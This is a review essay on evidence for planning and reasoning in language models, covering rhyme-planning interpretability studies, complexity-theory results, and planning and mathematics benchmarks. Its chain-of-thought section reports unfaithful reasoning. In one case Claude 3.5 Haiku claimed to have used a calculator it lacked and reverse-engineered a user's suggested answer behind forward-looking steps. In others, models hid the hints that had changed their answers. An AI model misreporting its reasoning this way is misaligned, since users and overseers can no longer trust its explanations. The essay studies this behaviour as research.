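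Ma and Rui first took the opening lines of 1,200 couplets written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, had each model complete them, and trained linear probes to predict the rhyme from the model's activations. The rhyme came eight tokens after the line break on average, but probes at the line break predicted it much better than probes at the first few tokens of the second line, which were closer to it. In Gemma-3, the line break's advantage over the first token of the second line rose from 11 percentage points in the smallest model to 38 in the largest. The line break also had a clear advantage in the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models.

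They then patched activations, using five pairs of first lines and 20 continuations of each. In Gemma-3-27B, patching the line break at layer 33 of 62 produced the other line's rhyme in 63% of continuations. With so few pairs, this figure is rough. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 48% to 78%, and the rates for single pairs ranged from 40% to 90%. But no other model came close. When Ma and Rui patched all layers at once, the largest model in each family produced the new rhyme this often:

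| Model | Patch at the last word of the first line | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

None of the other 11 models exceeded 7% at the line break.

At the line break, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B therefore have information about the rhyme that a probe can read but that has almost no effect on what they write. One explanation Ma and Rui suggest is that the line break attends strongly to the word before it and picks up its sound, but nothing later uses the result. If Ma and Rui had stopped after training the probes, they would probably have concluded that all the large models plan.

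In Gemma-3-27B, patches at the last word stopped working around layer 30, where patches at the line break started to work. Ma and Rui traced this handoff to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. Replacing the output of any one head had no measurable effect, but replacing all five produced the new rhyme in 46% of continuations. A stricter edit, which changed only the information that these heads carry from the last word to the line break, produced the new rhyme in 57%. Editing randomly chosen heads had no effect.

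*What's the plan?* reached much the same result by steering at the line break, which had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 2 9B. Ma and Rui didn't test any Gemma 2 models. Size alone can't explain this pattern, since a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters uses the line break and a Llama model with 70 billion doesn't. Tokenization can't fully explain it either. Qwen and Llama merge the comma at the end of the first line and the line break into one token, while Gemma models keep them separate, but the smaller Gemma 3 models still don't use the line break.

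Ma and Rui leave open whether Gemma-3-27B reads the line break when it writes a couplet normally, or whether the representation matters only when someone inserts a different one. Two findings in *What's the plan?* help with this because they don't involve inserting anything:

- In Gemma2 9B, a sparse feature that responds to words rhyming with "night" is also active at the line break after a first line with that rhyme. It isn't active at the end of the second line, when the model no longer needs a rhyme. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B responds to the words but not to the line break.
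- In Gemma3 27B, the researchers blocked attention to the last word of the first line, to the line break, or to both. The model still rhymed well when they blocked only one of them, but not when they blocked both.

The second result suggests that Gemma3 27B can get the rhyme from either position. This may also explain why steering works slightly less well at the line break than at the last word, since some information still reaches the second line directly from the unedited word.

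Swaps with the Jacobian lens could provide another test. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes results on poetry, but Neel Nanda's team failed to reproduce them on a Qwen model. Ma and Rui's results suggest that Qwen models handle rhyme differently, which may explain the failure, though Nanda didn't mention this possibility.

### A stored sound or a chosen word

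Even when a model uses the line break, it may have stored only the sound it has to match. In Gemma-3-27B, five attention heads copy information from the last word of the first line, and they may only be making it available one or two tokens later. Ma and Rui checked whether the new line rhymed with the word they inserted, but not whether the model had selected a particular rhyming word.

*What's the plan?* tested this on a smaller scale by steering towards either "night" or "light" at the line break after "The forest path seemed to shrink quite tight". Both words rhyme with "tight", so information about the sound alone couldn't favour either. The steering changed a word's probability by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B. The effect was weaker than when steering towards a whole family of rhymes, and the paper suggests that planning for a specific word may develop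 only in larger models.

Gemma3 27B therefore seems to store something about particular words, though less reliably than it stores the sound. There is better evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents a particular word, because the features for "rabbit" were already active when it wrote the original couplet, and suppressing them made it write another word with the same rhyme.

### Why the studies seem to disagree

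One paper calls planning universal, another finds a working planning site in a single open model, and a third reports that a model solves the same task by improvising. Most of this disagreement disappears once we compare where each study made its edits:

| Study | Model | Method | Position | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Swap features for words | Line break | Chosen word ends the line in 70% of cases |
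| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | Subtract features | Every step of one couplet | Effect only just before the rhyme |
| Jacopin | Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B | Swap features for words | Every token | Effect concentrated just before the rhyme |
| *What's the plan?* | 23 open models | Steer between rhyme families | Last word of the first line | Works in all |
| *What's the plan?* | 23 open models | Steer between rhyme families | Line break | Clear effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B |
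| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, up to 14B | Swap features for sounds | End of the first line | New rhyme in about 40% of cases in larger models |
| Ma and Rui | 14 open models | Patch activations | Line break | 63% in Gemma-3-27B, near zero in the others |

*What's the plan?* and Ma and Rui both found that edits at the last word work in many models, but edits at the line break work in very few. They draw different conclusions because *What's the plan?* uses whichever position works best and treats a successful edit as evidence of a plan, while Ma and Rui look for the point at which edits start working at the line break instead of at the word. Ma and Rui's standard is better because an edit at the last word can succeed without any plan.

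Jacopin also infers that six ordinary methods, including steering and activation patching, can't detect planning, because they failed to change the rhyme in Gemma 2 2B and only the edit to sparse features succeeded. This claim does conflict with the other papers. Ma and Rui changed the rhyme by patching in Llama-3 and Gemma-3 models with as few as 1 billion parameters. They edited the last word of the first line, whereas Jacopin edited the end of the prompt and aimed for specific words. The failures are therefore probably due more to the position and target of the edits than to the methods.

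### Two measures of backward planning

If a model chooses a rhyme in advance, that choice should also affect the words before the rhyme. Two of the studies measured this effect and got opposite results, including for some Qwen-3 models of the same sizes.

*What's the plan?* tests whether the second line of a couplet suggests its rhyme without the first. For example, after a first line ending in "brick", a model wrote "And stood for years, enduring every trick". The researchers delete the first line and the word "trick", and the model completes "And stood for years, enduring every". All the models produced a word with the original rhyme more often than they did after lines written for other rhymes, as we would expect if they had written the second line to suit its rhyme.

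Topic alone could explain this. A first line ending in "night" often leads to a second line about darkness, which makes "light" a likely last word whether or not the model planned it. The steered lines are better evidence. When the researchers steered the "brick" couplet towards rhymes with "pain", the model favoured "enduring sun and rain". Across the steered lines, the new rhyme came back about as often as the original rhyme did for unsteered lines, although the first line still ended in a word like "brick". Topic might still contribute a little, since a steering vector averaged over lines ending in "night", "light" and "bright" may also carry some of their meaning.

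Hanna and Ameisen instead compare two versions of the second line, the original and the one the model wrote when steered towards a new rhyme. They remove the last word of each version, keep the first line, and have the model complete the couplet while still steering it towards the new rhyme. If the steered line prepares for that rhyme, the model should produce it more often after the steered line than after the original. The model produced it about equally often after both.

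| | *What's the plan?* | Hanna and Ameisen |
|---|---|---|
| First line | Removed | Kept |
| Steering while the model completes the line | Off | On |
| Comparison | Lines written for other rhymes | The original second line |
| Result | Lines favour their own rhyme in every model | The steered line has no advantage |

The researchers also ran the comparison with the steering off. After the steered lines, the models returned to the original rhyme in nearly 60% of cases, so the steered lines still suited that rhyme fairly well. After the original lines, the models did so in nearly 100% of cases, but that figure is inflated because the researchers had selected couplets that rhymed.

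Both results can be true of the same model. "Enduring sun and" suggests "rain" by itself, so the first measure counts it as preparation. But a model that is already steering towards rhymes with "pain" can also finish "enduring every" with "pain". Because it finds the new rhyme after either version, the second measure detects no preparation, even though one line clearly leads to its rhyme better than the other. The first measure detects even slight preparation in the last few words, while the second detects it only if it still helps a model that has strong information about the rhyme.

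Other evidence suggests that models often prepare for a rhyme only shortly in advance. In Gemma2 9B, *What's the plan?* identified two attention heads that carry rhyme information into the second line. Giving only these heads the activations they have under steering reproduced 59–93% of steering's effect on the next word in four examples. The heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second, but usually affect the next word only near the end of that line. Similarly, Hanna and Ameisen found that in a few Qwen couplets, a feature for a particular word, such as "night", was active before the model wrote the whole phrase "in the night". They suggest that the model uses these features to plan short phrases but not lines.

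Even "like" in Claude's couplet comes only three words before "rabbit". The edits with "green" are better evidence of longer preparation, because "Upon the meadow's verdant green" differs from the original line starting with the first word.

Ma and Rui's 63% covers only the rhyme itself. The prompts they list already contain the first few words of the second line, such as "and hoped that", and Ma and Rui didn't measure whether the remaining words led up to the new ending. The best evidence of backward planning at the line break in open models is that steering Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B there gave scores on the deletion test similar to those from steering at the last word.

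### What couplets cannot show

The plans in these experiments cover one line. In Ma and Rui's study, the rhymes came about eight tokens after the line break. A model could plan that far ahead without planning a whole poem, an argument or a long piece of code.

The experiments also don't show that a model compares alternatives. Lindsey and colleagues describe Claude as considering several possibilities, because features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break. But both features may be active simply because the words rhyme with "grab it", and the model may then write "rabbit" because it goes better with carrots. To show comparison, researchers would need evidence that the model represents how the line would go with each word and uses this to choose between them.

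Ma and Rui also ran their probes on 1,200 passages of general text as a control, because ordinary prose rarely requires a particular sound at a particular place. The probes became less accurate the further ahead they predicted. At eight tokens ahead, they did no better than a baseline that used only token frequency, at any layer of the three models tested. The information the probes found at the line break was therefore specific to the couplet task.

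This control means we can't assume from the couplets that a model usually plans a later word in advance. It doesn't rule out planning in prose, because a probe that always predicts the eighth token ahead could miss a model that plans only occasionally and over varying distances.

Hanna and Ameisen tried to induce planning in prose. They took features for particular upcoming words from their couplet graphs and activated them while Qwen-3 models continued 100 passages from children's stories. The models often wrote the chosen word, and the larger ones sometimes led up to it with a suitable phrase, such as "had a recurring dream". But few outputs made sense while both containing the word and leading up to it, and the results were sensitive to how strongly the features were activated. Because the researchers chose the words, the experiment shows that these models can sometimes write towards a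 given word in prose, but not that they select one in advance.

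## Reasoning within the network and reasoning written out

A model that writes a line towards "rabbit" needs only one hidden result, the rhyme. Solving a puzzle or proving a theorem takes many results, most of which depend on earlier ones. People usually call this reasoning, and whether a language model does it depends a good deal on what the word requires. A definition that researchers can test has three conditions:

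1. The steps depend on one another, so a change to an early step changes the later ones.
2. Each step follows from the content of the earlier steps, not just from what texts of that kind usually contain.
3. The same method works on new material.

Claude 3.5 Haiku met the first condition on the Dallas question, because swapping Texas for California changed its answer to "Sacramento". GPT-4 failed the third condition on ciphers with an uncommon shift.

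A model can carry out reasoning steps in its activations during one forward pass, or it can write them as a chain of thought and read them back as input. *What's the plan?* makes the same distinction for plans, calling them implicit if they are in hidden activations and explicit if they are in the output. Each token the model writes starts another pass, so it can carry out more steps by writing more.

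### The constant-time argument

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, argued that a system that takes constant time to produce each token "cannot possibly be doing principled reasoning on its own". Their example is a yes-or-no question about whether a theorem follows from some statements in first-order logic, a formal language with terms such as "all" and "some". A program can eventually confirm any theorem that does follow, but there is no limit on how long this may take, and it may run forever on one that doesn't. A language model takes no longer over a hard theorem than over an easy one. In full, the argument is:

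1. Any correct general method for these questions takes longer on some than on others, without an upper limit.
2. A language model takes constant time to produce a token.
3. A model that answers in one token is therefore not using a correct general method.

The second premise is slightly wrong, because a pass over a longer text takes more computation, even though the number of layers stays the same. The conclusion still follows, but it is weaker than "no principled reasoning". A logician with ten seconds to answer also fails this standard, as does a theorem-proving program with a time limit. Many other problems need only a limited number of steps. Adding two-digit numbers, for example, takes only a few, so a network with a fixed number of layers could do it by a correct general method.

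The obvious reply is that a model can spend longer on harder questions by writing out its steps. Kambhampati and colleagues object in a footnote that this changes the nature of the original prompt or training. This objection was reasonable in 2024, when users often had to ask for the steps, and the same paper reports that asking did little to improve planning. It is less convincing now that developers use reinforcement learning to train models to write long chains of thought, because the chain is part of how the finished system normally answers.

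### What a fixed number of layers rules out

Complexity theory makes the limit more precise. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved that if a transformer stores its numbers with limited precision, a circuit with a fixed number of layers of threshold gates can compute anything the transformer computes in one pass. A threshold gate takes a list of zeros and ones and checks whether the number of ones is above or below some value. The class of problems these circuits can solve is called TC⁰.

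Under standard but unproven assumptions, TC⁰ excludes several problems that people associate with reasoning, including general versions of planning and logical satisfiability. Merrill and Sabharwal caution that the result concerns exact solutions for sufficiently long inputs, so a transformer may still solve short cases, and that it doesn't cover a model that reads back its own output.

Suppose a ball is under the first of five cups in a row, and someone makes four swaps:

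| Positions swapped | Where the ball is afterwards |
|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 3 |
| 3 and 5 | 5 |
| 2 and 4 | 5 |
| 2 and 5 | 2 |

A model that writes down the ball's position after each swap has an easy job. At every step, it needs only the last position it wrote and the next swap. Computer scientists call a system like this a finite automaton and write its rule as

qᵢ = δ(qᵢ₋₁, σᵢ),

where qᵢ is the state after step i (here, the ball's position), σᵢ is the next input (the swap), and δ is the rule that gives the new state.

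A model that has to answer at once can't write anything down, but it can combine neighbouring swaps in parallel. This takes fewer layers than handling one swap per layer, which would require a thousand layers for a thousand swaps. The first two swaps together move whatever is at position 1 to 5, 5 to 3 and 3 to 1. The last two together move 2 to 4, 4 to 5 and 5 to 2. Combining these results takes the ball from 1 to 5 and then from 5 to 2, so four swaps need two rounds. A thousand swaps need only ten rounds, because each round halves the number of items left and 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

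The number of layers therefore has to grow, but only very slowly. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, proved that this rate of growth is enough for every finite automaton, and also for deciding whether a path connects two points in a network. They then worked out how far particular models could get:

| Layers | Longest input for an automaton | Largest network for the path question |
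|---|---|---|
| 32 | 107 symbols | 128 points |
| 80 | 440,000 symbols | 2.1 billion points |

A fixed number of layers hardly limits a large model in practice on these two problems. The proof shows only that suitable parameters exist, and training may not find them, although in experiments on automata the depth networks needed to learn the task closely matched the theory. No shortcut of this kind is known for some other problems, such as working out everything that follows from a long list of rules like "if A and B, then C".

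Written steps help with those problems too. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, showed that what a transformer can do depends on how the number of steps grows with the length of the input, n:

| Written steps | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most slightly more |
| About n | Any finite automaton, such as the cups |
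| A power of n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary algorithm can solve in polynomial time |

According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a summary of the theory, a transformer can carry out any computer program if the number of steps is unlimited. These results assume an idealised form of attention, and they too are about what a transformer could do with some choice of parameters. They refute the constant-time argument as a general claim about models that write out their steps, but they can't show whether a particular model uses the steps it writes.

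### Whether the written steps do the work

The cup problem can be used to test whether a model relies on its written steps. Suppose a model has written "3, 5" and an experimenter changes the 5 to a 4. If the model works from its written steps, it should apply the third swap to 4 and get 2, then apply the fourth and answer 5. If it has already found the answer in its activations, it should still give the original answer, 2.

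Lanham and colleagues made edits like this in 2023, cutting chains of thought short or adding mistakes to them. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) reports that models could still reach the correct answer after these edits. When they did, the written steps may have been unnecessary. In the "two-hop curse" experiments, however, models could combine fictional facts from separate documents only by writing out the steps. *Lie to Me* (2026), a study of reasoning models, notes in its review of earlier work that the results of such tests depend on the task, the structure of the chain and the model. It makes sense that the task matters, since the written steps are most useful when one forward pass isn't enough.

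A chain of thought is faithful if its steps correspond to the computation that produced the answer. Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to check this in three examples from Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one, the model needed the square root of 0.64, and the graph showed it computing the square root of 64, consistent with its written reasoning. In another, it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it couldn't compute directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have, and the graph showed no sign of a calculation.

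In the third example, the model needed the same cosine and then had to multiply it by 5, but the user said they had worked out the final answer by hand and got 4. The model gave the cosine as 0.8. According to the graph, it got this value by dividing the suggested 4 by the 5 it was about to multiply by. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or division by 5 moved the model's value for the cosine away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the chain of thought ended at the new one. In the square-root example, changing the suggestion did not change the result.

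The written steps in the third example run forwards from the cosine to the answer, while the computation ran backwards. The text misreports the computation, but the hidden computation still has steps that depend on one another and follow from their content. An unfaithful chain of thought is therefore poor evidence that a model can't reason, though it does show that we can't rely on the written steps to learn how the model reasoned.

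Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, looked for the same problem on a larger scale. They gave models questions with and without a hint about the answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, mentioned it in 39% of cases. *Lie to Me* reports this figure beside its own result for the same model, 74.8%. The two figures are so far apart that neither is very useful as a general measure of how faithful R1's chain of thought is.

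Planted hints could also create a problem that rarely occurs without them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) therefore used ordinary questions without hints. One sign of unfaithfulness is that a model gives the same answer to two opposite questions and changes its reasoning to fit, for instance by arguing both that X is larger than Y and that Y is larger than X. Models trained to reason were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

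*What's the plan?* treats such rationalising as evidence of planning, because the model must represent the suggested answer internally before it writes the steps leading to it. The backward step from 4 to 0.8 fits this description well. But attention can read the suggested answer from the prompt at any time, so the model needn't have chosen or stored it. Such rationalising is therefore weaker evidence of forward planning than the "rabbit" example, where the word appeared nowhere in the text.

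A model may leave a hint out of its written chain of thought and still rely on the rest of the chain, just as a person may not mention the tip that led to a solution but still need pen and paper to work it through.

### Towers, boats and output limits

If models do use their written steps, longer chains should let them solve harder problems. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested this with four puzzles whose difficulty they could control. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which one moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks it takes at least

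2ⁿ − 1

moves, which is 7 for three disks, 255 for eight and 32,767 for fifteen.

Shojaee and colleagues compared reasoning models with similar models that don't write long chains of thought, for example Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its "thinking" turned on and off. On easy puzzles, the ordinary models did as well or better and used fewer tokens. On medium puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On hard ones, the accuracy of both fell to zero. As the puzzles neared that level of difficulty, the reasoning models also began to write shorter chains, although they had plenty of their 64,000 tokens left. Giving the models an explicit algorithm didn't help. The researchers concluded that the models had failed to develop problem-solving skills that generalise.

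Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the tests were at fault. (He credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing.) His best point concerns the River Crossing puzzle, in which pairs of people have to cross in a small boat without breaking a rule about who may be left with whom. Shojaee and colleagues used a boat for three with six or more pairs. Those puzzles have no solution, so failures on them are not evidence about reasoning. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) gives the condition. With a boat for k people, N pairs can cross only if k is at least 4 or N is at most 2k − 1, which for a boat for three means at most five pairs.

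Lawsen's other main objection is that a full list of moves for the Tower of Hanoi may not fit in the output. At about ten tokens per move, twelve disks need about 41,000 tokens and thirteen need about 82,000, which is over the limit. But most models failed before nine disks, where the list takes only about 5,000 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges this and suggests that the models chose to stop early. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reran the puzzle with a 30,000-token budget. No answer was cut off, and the paper concludes that token limits were not the main cause of failure.

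Some of the collapse could come from ordinary slips, because one illegal move spoils the whole solution. If a model gets each move right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes m moves correctly with probability pᵐ. At 99.9% per move, the chance of a correct solution is 77% for eight disks, 36% for ten and 2% for twelve. A model could therefore use the right method, make few errors and still appear to collapse. This would also explain why an explicit algorithm didn't help, since the model would make slips in following it, but it doesn't explain why the chains got shorter.

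Lawsen also asked several models for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, and reports very high accuracy, though from only a few trials. This is weak evidence of reasoning because programs for the Tower of Hanoi are standard textbook examples, and a model could have memorised one. The results leave the third condition of the definition above in doubt, because the models' method carried over to somewhat larger puzzles but became unreliable as the number of steps grew.

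### Planning benchmarks since then

One of the four puzzles, Blocks World, has a longer history as a test of planning. It involves rearranging stacks of blocks by moving one block at a time. When Kambhampati and colleagues gave models 600 such problems without a worked example, GPT-4 solved 35% and Claude 3 Opus 59%. They then replaced the names of the actions and objects with misleading ones. This doesn't affect an ordinary planning program, which uses only the rules, but GPT-4 solved one problem out of 600 and Claude 3 Opus solved none. Kambhampati and colleagues inferred that the models were mostly retrieving approximate plans. This was good evidence about those models, since they failed a clear test of whether their method still worked when only the names changed.

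Newer models do much better. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) tested several on problems from a 2023 planning competition, along with programs written specifically for planning. Its 45 Blocks World problems aren't the ones from 2024, so only the scores within this table are comparable:

| System | Problems solved, out of 45 |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3 |
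| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 |
| GPT-5 | 21 |
| Best of three planning programs | 29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34 |

In two of the other seven domains, both of which have repetitive patterns of actions, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all matched or beat every planning program. The claim that language models can't produce working plans by themselves is therefore out of date. Disguising the names in a problem is still a useful way to check how models produce those plans. GPT-4.1 solved 20 problems across the eight domains with ordinary names and none with disguised ones, so at least that model still relied on what the words meant.

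### Games and theorems that were new to the model

Planning competitions use familiar types of problems. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the nonprofit ARC Prize, consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, then plan a series of actions. People can solve all the games.

In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the newest OpenAI model, each from a different harness, the software that connects a model to the games. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which lets the model carry forward only notes that it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, which also preserves the model's reasoning state between requests and compresses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. The 62.7% is the score to compare with other companies' models,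 since all of them get the same minimal interface. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that a widely repeated comparison, 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, mixed the two harnesses.

Much of the adapter's benefit probably comes from keeping a better record of the game, not from keeping long chains of thought. With reasoning effort at maximum, Astra scored 98.6% with the adapter and 62.7% without it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar improvement for GPT-5.6 Sol. Keeping the model's earlier reasoning may explain some of these gains, but the adapter changes two things at once, and with reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% with it and 35.2% without.

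Astra's notes are more informative than the scores. Astra invented a shorthand for each game, recording positions, rules and planned moves in entries such as "retract10 to2". In the adapter, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels, so it wasn't finding solutions by trying everything. This is strong evidence that its methods carry over to new material. ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence, because the games are small and deterministic and have fixed goals.

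Unsolved mathematics is a harder test. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced 68 significant problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. Models must prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. With one attempt and $300 per problem, Astra solved 2 of the 68, and the four other models solved none. In further attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups, Astra solved three more, at a total cost of over $220,000.

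A low score here doesn't show that a model can't reason, since hardly any mathematician could solve these problems either. The Lean format also adds work; another AI-generated proof of an Erdős result took 18 pages in ordinary language and 1.2 million lines in Lean. The set is also becoming less useful for testing new models. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the problems had solutions by 29 October, many from a single release of proofs by OpenAI.

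### What these successes show about mechanism

Astra can't have memorised its proofs, because nobody had solved the problems before. Lean also guarantees that every step follows from earlier ones. The finished proofs therefore meet the first two conditions for reasoning as fully as any text can, but they don't record the search that led to them.

Epoch AI's set-up gave the model a good deal of help with that search. It could run programs, use computer algebra, delegate work to copies of itself and consult 476,000 mathematics papers. It could also keep checking proofs until one passed. Suppose each attempt at some step has only a 1% chance of success. After 300 independent attempts, the chance that at least one has worked is

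1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

A model that guesses poorly can therefore still do well if it makes enough guesses and a perfect checker tests them. Kambhampati and colleagues proposed almost exactly this in 2024, with a language model suggesting plans and separate programs checking them. A sceptic can accept both their position and the Erdős results.

That explanation works less well for the competition problems that Gemini solved, or for Astra's 62.7% in the Standard harness. The models had no outside search program in those tests, so any search had to take place in the text they wrote or in their activations. In a separate ARC-AGI-3 set-up, Astra could run code and wrote its own maze solvers and planners. ARC Prize rightly treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

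Reinforcement learning doesn't settle the question either. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists it, along with pretraining and alignment work, as a basis of the model. Like the training loss, a reward for right answers favours any method that produces them. The reward may strengthen a general procedure, a large collection of heuristics, or repeated checking and retrying, and none of these has to match the written explanation.

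To find out which of them Astra uses, someone would have to change a step and see whether the later steps change too, as in the example with the cups. ARC Prize couldn't do this with the reasoning state its adapter preserves, because OpenAI doesn't let it see that state.
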